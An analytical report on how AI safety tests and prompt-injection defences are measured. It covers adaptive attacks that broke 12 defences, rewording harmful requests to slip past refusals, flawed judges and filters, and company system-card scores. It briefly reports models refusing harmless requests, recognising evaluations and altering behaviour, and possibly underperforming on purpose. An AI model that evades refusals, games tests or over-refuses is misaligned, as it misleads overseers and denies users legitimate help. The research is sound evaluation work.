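The gap between the static and adaptive columns is partly due to a difference in effort. The search could query the system up to 800 times per case, while the static attack was a single old template. Against Spotlighting on Gemini, successful searches took a median of 14 queries. If the static attack had an independent 28% chance of working on each try in every case, at least one of 14 tries would work 99% of the time. Cases probably differ too much for that assumption to hold, but a fairer comparison would give the static attack as many tries as the search.

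The static test was also less misleading than the headline figures suggest. On Gemini, five of the seven defences had a static ASR of 15% or more, so the old template had already shown that they were weak. Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break, but their table doesn't support this well. PIGuard and MELON both had a static ASR of 0% on Gemini, yet PIGuard was the hardest to break and MELON was no easier to break than the rest.

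The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small model from OpenAI, are stronger evidence against static tests. Its static ASR was 0% with every defence and with none. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with the Protect AI detector. A developer who had only the static results would have concluded that the model was already safe and needed none of the defences.

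The Spotlighting results also suggest that a defence can fail in general and still do some good. Nasr and colleagues write that defences based on prompting offer no improvement over an undefended model. This is true of their Gemini results but hard to reconcile with their GPT-5 Mini results, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 test cases, sampling error alone can't explain a difference that large. They think a bigger search budget would raise the rate for GPT-5 Mini too, and they may be right, since separate runs of their search varied a lot.

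MELON provides one direct comparison of attacks made with and without knowledge of the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 76% against MELON with no description of the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Most of the success came from trying attacks and observing the results. This suggests that secrecy is a poor way to protect a system, because an attacker who can experiment doesn't need a description of the defence.

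Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be beaten at all, not how hard it is to beat. In their view, a defence that fails after a cluster of graphics processors has attacked it for a day isn't truly secure. Athalye and colleagues had similarly argued that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is reasonable when the difference is a few seconds, but less obviously so when a defence takes ten months to break. Some work, such as FAR.AI's estimates for jailbreaks, measures the attacker's effort instead.

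For each defence, they also picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed. This is the right way to look for a weakness, but, as they say, it means the figures can't be used to rank defences. They tested the defences on different benchmarks with different attackers, and the attack success rate for PIGuard might be as low as 71% only because they didn't find the best attack.

The 12 failures are evidence about defences that try to make a model or detector recognise attacks, and they don't show that every approach to prompt injection will fail. The researchers left out systems in which the agent settles its plan before reading any outside text. Planted instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed against them in most of the test cases. The researchers add that these systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini are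 also no longer recent models, and other researchers tested different agents in 2026.

A defence that a skilled attacker can beat may still stop most people. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they call limited but useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks. The success rates in their competition can't settle how well a defence works against ordinary users, because the rates depend heavily on who took part and how often participants repeated themselves. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and only 0.4% with it. But in another task on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting was on, and Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to attack.

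### When an attack fails

Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove that a defence is robust; it can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They say a developer should try as hard as possible to break her own defence, then make it easy for others to try. They also warn against treating their automated attacks as a new target, since developers could tune defences to them as they did to the old lists of attacks.

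This follows from the fact that attacks establish a lower bound on the worst case. Only a successful attack raises that bound. An upper bound would require a mathematical proof. Researchers have produced such proofs for small image models, but the methods don't scale to large language models.

A failed attack can still be informative if there is reason to think it was strong. Tramèr and colleagues stopped after lowering the accuracy of the defence described above to 11% and 37%, and explained why they didn't expect to lower it much further. The defence and their attack were both simple, and giving the attack more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Athalye and colleagues also suggest testing an attack by letting it alter a picture without limit. It should then always succeed, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.

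*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that this check can't be used on language models. A jailbreak can already contain any text, yet automated attacks often fail even against undefended models unless people put in a lot of work. When an attack fails, it can therefore be very hard to tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

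Schwinn and colleagues published this position paper in February 2025, eight months before the study of 12 defences, but it contains the most direct challenge to the strict rule. They agree that adaptive attacks are crucial and that most past defences were flawed. But they worry that the field won't progress if every study takes on the whole problem of harmful behaviour at once. A small change in the requests, the attack or the judge can then alter the result, and other researchers can't tell whether a new defence helped.

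They propose working on narrower problems with clear answers. A researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which is much easier to check than whether a response is harmful. Or she could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular input. She would then know that a successful input exists, so any attack that fails to find one must be inadequate. This is a good way to make failures interpretable, at least for developing better attacks.

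Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards with standard attacks and open models. They would have developers test a new defence on a broad, well-documented set of attacks so that results are comparable. Here they do disagree with the security researchers. Tramèr and colleagues would have developers concentrate entirely on adaptive attacks and put everything else in an appendix. A standard set lets researchers compare two defences, but developers can also overfit to it, since the informal rule is that any given attack can be blocked.

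Schwinn and colleagues admit that simplified problems could create false confidence. They note that people could jailbreak many leading models with small changes of wording that automated attacks had missed. They also argue that the analogy with images is limited, because a language model outputs text that a filter can read, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label. Filters may therefore work better for chatbots than detectors did for images.

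They predicted that few outsiders would repeat the earlier pattern of breaking published defences, because language models are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient. That has held up only in part. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences by the end of the year, but they had staff from three leading AI companies and hundreds of contestants, which most researchers checking a colleague's defence don't have.

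Leaderboards worked fairly well for image classifiers because standard attacks could reliably break an undefended model, and organisers could exclude defences that were hard to test. Language models have no such standard attack yet. The search by Nasr and colleagues failed in a quarter of cases against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, and those failures would count as safety on a leaderboard that relied on it.

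## The case that many safety tests measure the wrong thing

Security researchers criticise safety tests for using weak attacks, but other researchers think many of the tests measure the wrong thing to begin with. If a score mostly reflects how a model reacts to words such as "steal", it is poor evidence of safety, and testers can't learn what it meant by using a stronger attack.

This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. An intelligence test with many rare words, for example, may partly measure schooling.

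Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations the way biologists read each other's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In her example, the evidence that a treatment suppresses production of a protein is that treated cells contain less of it, but the cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster.

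A 99% refusal rate on AdvBench raises a similar doubt. This rate measures how a model responds to 520 particular sentences. To conclude that the model is safe, a tester has to assume that people who want to do harm write sentences like these, that the model refuses because it recognises the harm, and that an answer would have been dangerous. The last assumption is questionable for AdvBench, since a search engine could answer half of a small sample of its requests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, considers it very difficult to ensure that test results are very informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

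### Requests that announce their purpose

Golchin and Wetter examined the other two assumptions. They counted the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found many that make bad intentions obvious, such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that even fairly unskilled criminals rarely write like this. They have no data on how criminals word their requests, but their claim is a reasonable guess, because anyone who expects a refusal has a reason to be less blunt.

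They also measured how often the requests repeat each other. A program turned each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored every pair for similarity, with 1 meaning identical. Over 45% of AdvBench items were near-identical to another item at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its items counted as duplicates at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% of a matching mathematics sample.

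Near-duplicate requests make a test effectively smaller than it looks. Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates in AdvBench, which left 207 of the 520 requests. For a system that fails half the time, this raises the standard error of the measured failure rate from 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. But the average attack success rate (ASR) on those 207 requests was still only 3.86%, so repetition isn't the main reason that models do well on AdvBench.

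A language model then reworded each request to remove the alarming language but keep the harmful aim. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for ten models before and after this rewording.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
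| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Mean | 3.86% | 87.54% | 10.55% | 79.10% |

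The result also held on StrongREJECT, a third public set of harmful requests, which was not used to design the rewording. The mean attack success rate there rose from 3.54% to 88.06%.

The order of the models matters as much as the averages, and rewording the requests changed it. GPT-4o tied for the lowest rate on the original HarmBench requests but had the highest rate on the reworded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same on AdvBench. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the original and reworded results is about 0.2 on AdvBench and slightly below zero on HarmBench. Ten models are too few to estimate this precisely, and many of the reworded rates are too close together to rank with confidence. Still, a buyer who used the original HarmBench scores to choose the model that best resists indirect requests would have done no better than chance.

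### How well the rewording result holds up

Golchin and Wetter checked whether models answered the reworded requests only because the rewording had made the requests harmless. They gave their judge the aim of the original request, and it counted a response as a success only if the response served that aim and gave details someone could use in the real world. This standard was stricter than the one for original requests, where a response only had to be unsafe. The judge still rated an average of 98% or more of the unsafe responses as practical.

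The judge was GPT-5.1, the same language model that had done the rewording. If GPT-5.1 tends to treat a harmful aim as preserved when a person would consider it lost, it could have made that mistake at both stages. As a check, three human experts rated 100 of the responses. The judge agreed with their majority verdict 90% of the time on whether a response was unsafe and 94% of the time on whether it was practical.

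This is weaker support than it sounds. If about 88% of the sampled responses were unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would have agreed with the experts about 88% of the time. Golchin and Wetter also note that the experts agreed with each other on safety only 82% of the time, and conclude that the judge did better than people do. But they compared the judge with the majority of three experts, and the experts with each other in pairs. A majority is easier to agree with because it cancels out some individual mistakes. If the experts erred independently, 82% agreement between pairs means each was right about 90% of the time. A fourth expert of the same quality would have matched the majority about 88% of the time, so the judge was about as good as a person.

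Judge error can't explain much of the result. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement on safety runs from 83% to 95%. Even if the judge was wrong about 17% of all responses and every mistake was a false alarm, the mean attack success rate on reworded AdvBench requests would fall from 87.54% to about 70%, still far above 3.86%. It is less certain how dangerous the responses were, because the experts read them but nobody tried them out.

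Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming language largely drives refusals. Their experiment shows that models that refuse the blunt version of a request often answer an indirect one, but it can't show how much of that difference comes from the alarming words. The rewording changed more about each request than its vocabulary, and Golchin and Wetter don't report the effect of each change separately.

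The figures in the table come from a single rewording, written with no feedback from the model under test. A developer could therefore have found the weakness with another fixed list of requests, without an adaptive attacker. A security researcher might still call the rewording just another jailbreak, and the paper does use it as one. When the rewording model could learn from its failed attempts and try again, the ASR reached 90% or more on every model.

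The study also includes no harmless requests written in the same indirect style, such as the paired harmless prompts in the FORTRESS benchmark. A developer could reduce the reworded ASR to zero by training a model to refuse anything indirect, and that would count as a success on these tests. Some models refuse the balloon question because it contains the word "stab", which suggests that sensitivity to words leads models to refuse harmless requests as well as comply with harmful ones.

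Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI and could gain business if developers stopped trusting free public datasets. This is less worrying because anyone can count the duplicates in AdvBench, and the paper includes the prompts and settings needed to repeat the rest. Beyer and colleagues, who work at universities and research institutes, had also complained a year earlier that AdvBench is highly repetitive and too straightforward.

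Golchin and Wetter's claim that developers' in-house benchmarks probably have the same fault deserves more caution, because they didn't see those benchmarks. They infer the fault because the rewording worked on every developer's models, although the developers' own tests had found these models reasonably safe. That is plausible, but a developer could have good tests and still release a model with known weaknesses. Current models may also do better, since most of the ten models have newer successors, and Golchin and Wetter shared their findings with the affected developers and worked with them on improvements.

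### Scores that depend on the set-up

Even with good requests, an ASR partly depends on the tester's software. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using several set-ups that a competent researcher might choose. They varied the standard text that surrounds a user's message, the rules for excluding attacks that a real user couldn't type, and the numerical precision of the model. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, which contains standing instructions to the model. Some of this variation may be chance. Papers often omit these details, and readers then can't tell whether a 10-point improvement came from the defence or the set-up.

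Another experiment showed that mishandling an invisible spacing character could cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 28%. A mistake like this weakens the attack and so makes the model look safer. Someone testing her own defence may not look for an error that improves her results.

The choice of prompts is another problem. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little explanation of how the researchers picked them. In a 2024 paper, Guan and colleagues tested a method of training models to reason about safety. They had private datasets much larger than the public ones, and Beyer and colleagues calculate that some of the 2024 paper's key results would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone. Other researchers checking such results must either accept a lot of noise or trust prompts they can't see.

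Some requests in public tests also measure whether a developer agrees with the test's writers about what a model should refuse. AdvBench, for example, contains questions about drugs that are illegal in some countries but not in others. A developer may deliberately let its model answer these questions, and the model will then look less safe than one with a stricter policy. Beyer and colleagues think public tests should stick to requests that nearly every developer would want a model to refuse. This would make comparisons fairer, but it would leave out the difficult cases on which developers disagree.

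Comparisons between attacks can mislead even when everyone uses the same requests. Suppose a researcher gives a new jailbreak 50 tries per request and compares the result with an earlier figure for plain requests with one response each. Based on results that Chouldechova and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B Chat, a jailbreak that did nothing could appear to raise the attack success rate by 52 points. The one-response figure estimates how often a model gives an unsafe answer, while the 50-try figure estimates how many requests a user can get answered by trying repeatedly. Either can be useful, but the difference between them doesn't measure the jailbreak's effect.

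A biased judge can similarly distort a comparison, but the result of a comparison may hold under a different judge even when the scores change. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) re-scored their tests of defences with three more judges from different providers. Every reported comparison kept the same direction and significance, though the ASR depended on the judge. This supports using an imperfect judge to compare two versions of a system, as long as its mistakes affect both versions about equally. It gives much weaker support to a rule that a model is safe enough if its ASR is below 1%.

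### Refusals that a filter didn't cause

If a chatbot with a separate filter, or guardrail, refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, a developer may credit the filter, even though the model would have refused many of them by itself. Zhang and colleagues counted the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately. The filter sends a fixed message when it blocks a request, so they could count its blocks exactly and then have a judge count the model's refusals among the remaining responses.

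They put the same filter in front of two small open models and tested them with 100 HarmBench requests at a time. The filter's share of all refusals depended on what it could read:

| What the filter could read | Requests it blocked, out of 100 | Its share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the request came through a channel it doesn't cover | 0 | 0% |
| The request as the attacker had disguised it | 28–30 | 41–45% |
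| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | 99% |

Only the first two situations can occur in real use, since no attacker supplies the plain request along with the disguised one. But test software often stores both versions, so it's easy to give the filter the plain one by mistake. The filter appeared to cut the attack success rate by 38 to 59 points when given the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points when given the disguised one. For another defence, the largest measured benefit shrank from 63 points to a statistically insignificant 3.

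The share of requests a filter refuses can overstate the harm it prevents. In the realistic case, the filter blocked 28 to 30 requests in each of the four combinations of model and attack, or 116 altogether, but successful attacks fell by only 59. About half of the blocked requests would therefore probably have failed anyway, because the model would have refused them or given a useless answer.

This matters when a developer changes the model behind the filter. Zhang and colleagues first tested two filters with a model that was good at refusing by itself, using requests sent through a channel that only one of the filters covers. Both filters looked good, because the system refused all 100 requests with the first and 91 with the second. But the first filter had blocked 99 requests and the second had blocked none. They then used a model that answered many such requests. The filter that covered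 the channel cut the attack success rate from 60% to 2%, while two filters that didn't cover it left the rate at about 60%. A developer who had chosen a filter by its score with the first model could have ended up with one that gave no protection on that channel.

The exact shares come from two small models and one filter and would differ in other setups, but Zhang and colleagues got almost the same result when they repeated the main comparison on new data. They also read the code of four other test programs and a popular benchmark. Most of the five stored requests in a way that made the mistake possible, but the researchers could show inflated results only in their own work. How often the mistake affects published scores is unknown.

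Over-refusal also made some of the defences look better than they were. In tests of Gemini models, the set-up with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

### Safety or general ability?

A safety score can also rise simply because models are becoming more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of several ordinary ability tests into one capability score for each of dozens of models, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. The paper warns that developers could present ordinary progress as progress on safety, as companies sometimes exaggerate their environmental record.

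If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores between models. The benchmark can still be accurate, because a more capable model may be safer in some ways, such as giving fewer false medical answers. But it adds little information to a capability test, and it can't show whether a developer's safety work achieved anything.

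This criticism seems to apply less to tests of refusal. In the original AgentDojo runs, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The results Golchin and Wetter published in 2026 also show no obvious link between capability and refusal, although they weren't studying the question. On the original AdvBench requests, Qwen2.5 7B had a lower attack success rate than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro. Whether a model refuses blunt requests probably depends more on what its developer trained it to do than on how capable it is.

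### Models that recognise a test

General ability may cause a different problem, because a capable model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models recognised some evaluations and changed their behaviour. The company thinks they may do this more consistently than researchers believe, since its methods of detecting it are imperfect. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by basing some on real internal transcripts. Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about what a test was for, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.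 The models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the measured rates did not match real use. This evidence concerns AI agents that ignore restrictions, and it may not carry over to jailbreaks, where the user is trying to make the model misbehave.

### Anthropic's advice on building tests

AI companies have known about many of these problems for years. In October 2023, Anthropic wrote that many existing sets of tests were limited as indicators of a model's abilities or safety. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), which offers advice based on the company's own experience, goes further. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

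Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. This definition covers harm to people who have no bad intent but could be harmed themselves, such as a user who asks about the right dose of a drug. AdvBench and HarmBench leave out such people, and a refusal may not help them.

Anthropic argues that refusal rates are a poor measure of safety even for some of the most sensitive subjects. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refused every such conversation would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to support someone in a crisis or direct them to human help. On biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold the practical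 details that would enable harm. It recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Anthropic also wants tests to include longer conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Most of the commonly used jailbreak sets consist of single messages, so they can't detect these later failures, however many prompts they contain.

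The rest of the advice is about reliability. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends checking automated judges against human experts, publishing margins of error, and documenting the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the test. It also warns that small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options, can change results. It wants measurement specialists to work with subject experts, who know which risks are realistic and what a good response looks like.

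These recommendations are sensible, but some make testing harder. Counting refusals is crude, but people can usually agree on whether a model refused. Deciding whether an answer about a virus would help a student but not a terrorist takes an expert, and experts will disagree. In the check by Golchin and Wetter, people disagreed on 18% of comparisons even when they only had to call a response safe or unsafe. A developer who switches to a more meaningful measure may therefore need more test items, and several experts for each one, to detect the same improvement.

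Outsiders also have limited means of checking whether a company follows such advice. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A company can publish its margins of error and its judge's accuracy, which would show how precise its scores are, without releasing any test prompts. But an outsider would need to see at least some of the prompts to tell whether they resemble what people with harmful aims ask.

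## The case that benchmark gains are real and harder tests can track them

AI companies know that safety tests have these faults, but they still use the scores to compare one model with the next. They rarely defend this at length, but their practice implies that a score is useful as long as it separates better models from worse ones. When nearly every model passes a test, they build a harder one.

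Most of the evidence for this view comes from system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and how they tested it. The cards usually give the percentage of responses that were safe, so a score of 99% corresponds to an ASR of 1%.

### OpenAI's Standard, Challenging and Production sets

In its system card for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, OpenAI (2024) compared it with the older GPT-4o. On the company's Standard set of requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hateful material or criminal advice, GPT-4o gave safe responses to 99% and o1 to 100%. OpenAI also wrote a harder Challenging set to measure further progress, on which GPT-4o scored 71% and o1 92%. On the most toxic conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4o scored 94.5% and o1 98%.

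The Standard set was saturated, meaning that systems scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. A one-point difference on it corresponded to a 21-point difference on the Challenging set. Detecting the same relative improvement also takes far more prompts on a saturated test. If a new model halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 4,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With harder prompts that raise those rates to 20% and 10%, the tester needs about 200 per model.

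According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the Standard set no longer usefully measured small changes in safety, and the company planned to stop publishing it. OpenAI replaced it with Production Benchmarks, a set it had introduced with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks online. The conversations in the new set resemble those in real use, cover several languages and mostly contain many messages. A language model judges the responses.

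In the first published results from the new set, the faster version of GPT-5 did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with crime, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the responses about sexual exploitation and judged the violations to be of low severity. These results show that new models do not pass the test automatically.

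### Scores on the hard set in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company built Production Benchmarks around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, and that error rates on the set don't represent average traffic. The table below combines scores from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

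| Safe responses | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.5 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 95.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Non-violent crime | 99.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 94.3% | 86.8% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 98.7% | 95.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
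| Sexual content | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

Sol scored higher than GPT-5.1 in four categories and lower in the other four. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not overfitted to the set, since overfitting should raise scores. The results also give little support to a claim that these models got steadily safer.

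GPT-5.5 appears twice because its scores changed in seven of the eight categories between April and July. OpenAI says it tests recent versions of older models, and its policies, judges and datasets change over time. For example, the April score for hate was low because the judge had penalized translating hateful text, which OpenAI allows. By July, OpenAI had also merged harassment into that category. In five categories, the score changed more when OpenAI retested GPT-5.5 than when it replaced GPT-5.5 with Sol.

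The scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 are identical in both cards, even for the category that OpenAI merged. OpenAI therefore probably copied them from the earlier card, so only the last two columns of the table make a fair comparison.

Some categories also seem very small. Every published extremism score for these models is consistent with a set of 53 conversations, and every gore score with a set of 65. If the gore set has 65 conversations, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and Sol's apparent decline on gore amounts to six conversations. OpenAI made the test harder, which reduces the number of prompts it needs, but some categories may still have too few.

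A better statistical method can help detect declines. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) used a paired test, which compares two models only on the prompts where one failed and the other didn't. The test found two significant declines from GPT-5.3 Instant, from 87% to 70% on gore and from 86% to 81% on sexual content. OpenAI released the model with an additional safeguard meant to stop graphic sexual content from reaching users. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, a larger step up in ability, did at least as well as Sol across the Production Benchmarks.

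### Estimates from ordinary conversations

A set of difficult conversations can't show how often a model will give unsafe responses in everyday use. OpenAI began to estimate this rate with GPT-5.4. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model rewrite the final response. An automated judge then labels the new responses.

OpenAI used this method to estimate that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would violate its harassment policy. On the hard set, GPT-5.5 failed in 17.8% of harassment conversations, a rate more than 300 times higher. Both figures can be right because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment. But a company could make the same model sound very safe or quite unsafe by quoting only one figure.

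OpenAI called these estimates experimental in April. By July it had studied the method further and renamed it deployment simulation. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's responses to the model's own past traffic and compared them with what the model had done. The median error was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI couldn't check its April forecasts against later use because it had changed the method too much by then.

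The simulation predicted that Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5 overall, but that sexual violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. The hard set did not show this rise, with GPT-5.5 scoring 94.4% and Sol 94.8%. The predicted rise may be chance, since OpenAI used a lenient threshold for significance and didn't correct for testing many categories. If it is real, a developer who used only the hard set would have missed a change that affects ordinary users.

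So few people try to make biological weapons that even a large sample of ordinary traffic may not include any of their requests, and those requests may look nothing like the rest. Such samples therefore estimate common harms well but are a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker.

### Replacing the jailbreak tests

OpenAI's jailbreak tests also became saturated and were replaced. In 2024 OpenAI used four collections of known jailbreaks, from ChatGPT traffic, public sources, human testers and the academic benchmark StrongREJECT. By August 2025, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe responses to at least 99.5% of prompts in each category of a test based on StrongREJECT.

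With GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced that test with one in which a simulated attacker talks to the model over several messages and changes strategy during the conversation. OpenAI reports the worst case for a given number of attempts, so a model that resists 99 attacks and gives in to one has failed. This method is much closer to what security researchers ask for.

On the harder test, GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, though OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test. It also noted that the judge has to be reliable across all the attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses, and its mistakes are independent, a model that resists all 100 attacks still has about a 39% chance of being marked as failing.

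OpenAI's tests for prompt injection show how a test can saturate while the problem remains. One of them hides instructions in material from connected services, such as email. Scores rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 99.8% for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test items came from the same data it used for training, so the scores don't show how well a model handles new attacks. OpenAI dropped the test in September because it was saturated.

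### Anthropic's harder tests

Anthropic's recent models also got nearly perfect scores on its standard set of 6,000 handwritten prompts, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The company still found the set useful for catching models that had become worse, but wanted a harder test. For each of 14 policy areas, it used software to generate 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. It then made the harmful requests less explicit and added academic framing or long justifications to the harmless ones.

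Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.64% of harmful requests in the standard set and 99.18% in the harder one. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the standard set covers seven languages and the harder set only English. The standard set also includes requests about explosives that the harder one leaves out. The table uses only the standard set's English prompts.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, standard | Same, harder | Refusals of harmless requests, standard | Same, harder |
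|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

In English, the harder set of harmful requests was barely harder for any of the models, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on it. This is surprising because in Golchin and Wetter's rewording experiment, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered most of the indirect requests. Anthropic's newer models may have become much better at recognising indirect requests, or Anthropic's rewording may have been milder or its judge more forgiving. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because the two tests used different models, prompts and judges. If the rewording was too mild, Anthropic's new test was also too easy.

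The results on harmless requests make a stronger case for harder tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused almost none of these requests in the standard set but 8.5% of those in the harder set. Anthropic found that when someone explained at length why they wanted harmless information, the model treated the explanation as a possible attempt to deceive it. It could therefore refuse a medical student who described her coursework, even though it might have answered if she had asked more bluntly.

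The order of the models also reversed. Opus 4.6 refused the most harmless requests in the standard set but the fewest in the harder set. Anyone who had used the saturated standard set to find the least over-cautious model would have chosen one of the two worst on the harder set. The harder set may soon be saturated too, since Opus 4.6 already answers 99.96% of the harmless requests in it.

### Why image recognition is an imperfect precedent

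The best general evidence that benchmark gains can be real is still the ImageNet test that Recht and colleagues rebuilt in 2019. Models were less accurate on the new test, but they ranked in nearly the same order as before. Developers of language models could reasonably hope that improvement on their own tests also carries over to new ones.

But nobody chose the new pictures to fool a particular model. If a developer cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 1%, people who send harmful requests at random will get a tenth as many unsafe responses. An attacker who keeps rewording his request, however, may need only about 100 attempts instead of 10 to get what he wants.

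Models can also rank differently when an attacker chooses the wording. One model might fail on only 1% of possible wordings, all of them easy to guess, while another fails on 3% that are very hard to find. The first model would then be easier to attack, despite its better average score.

Even so, the developers' position is fairly strong for harms that don't involve an attacker. A distressed teenager who mentions self-harm isn't looking for a weakness in the chatbot, and cutting the failure rate in such conversations from 8% to 2% would help users like her a great deal. The argument from average scores is weakest for weapons and cyberattacks, where one patient person can do enormous damage.

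### Choosing prompts that an older model failed

Building a test from a model's failures creates a separate problem. Imagine two equally safe models and a pool of 10,000 prompts. Each model has a 2% chance of failing on any of 9,000 easy prompts and a 30% chance on any of 1,000 hard ones. The developer runs the older model once and gets about

9,000 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.30 = 180 + 300 = 480

failures. She makes these 480 prompts her new test and runs the newer model on them. It fails on about

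180 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.30 = 93.6

of them, or 19.5%. The older model failed on all 480, by construction, so the newer one seems about five times safer. In fact they are identical, and each fails on 4.8% of the full pool. Many prompts got into the test only because the older model was unlucky on them.

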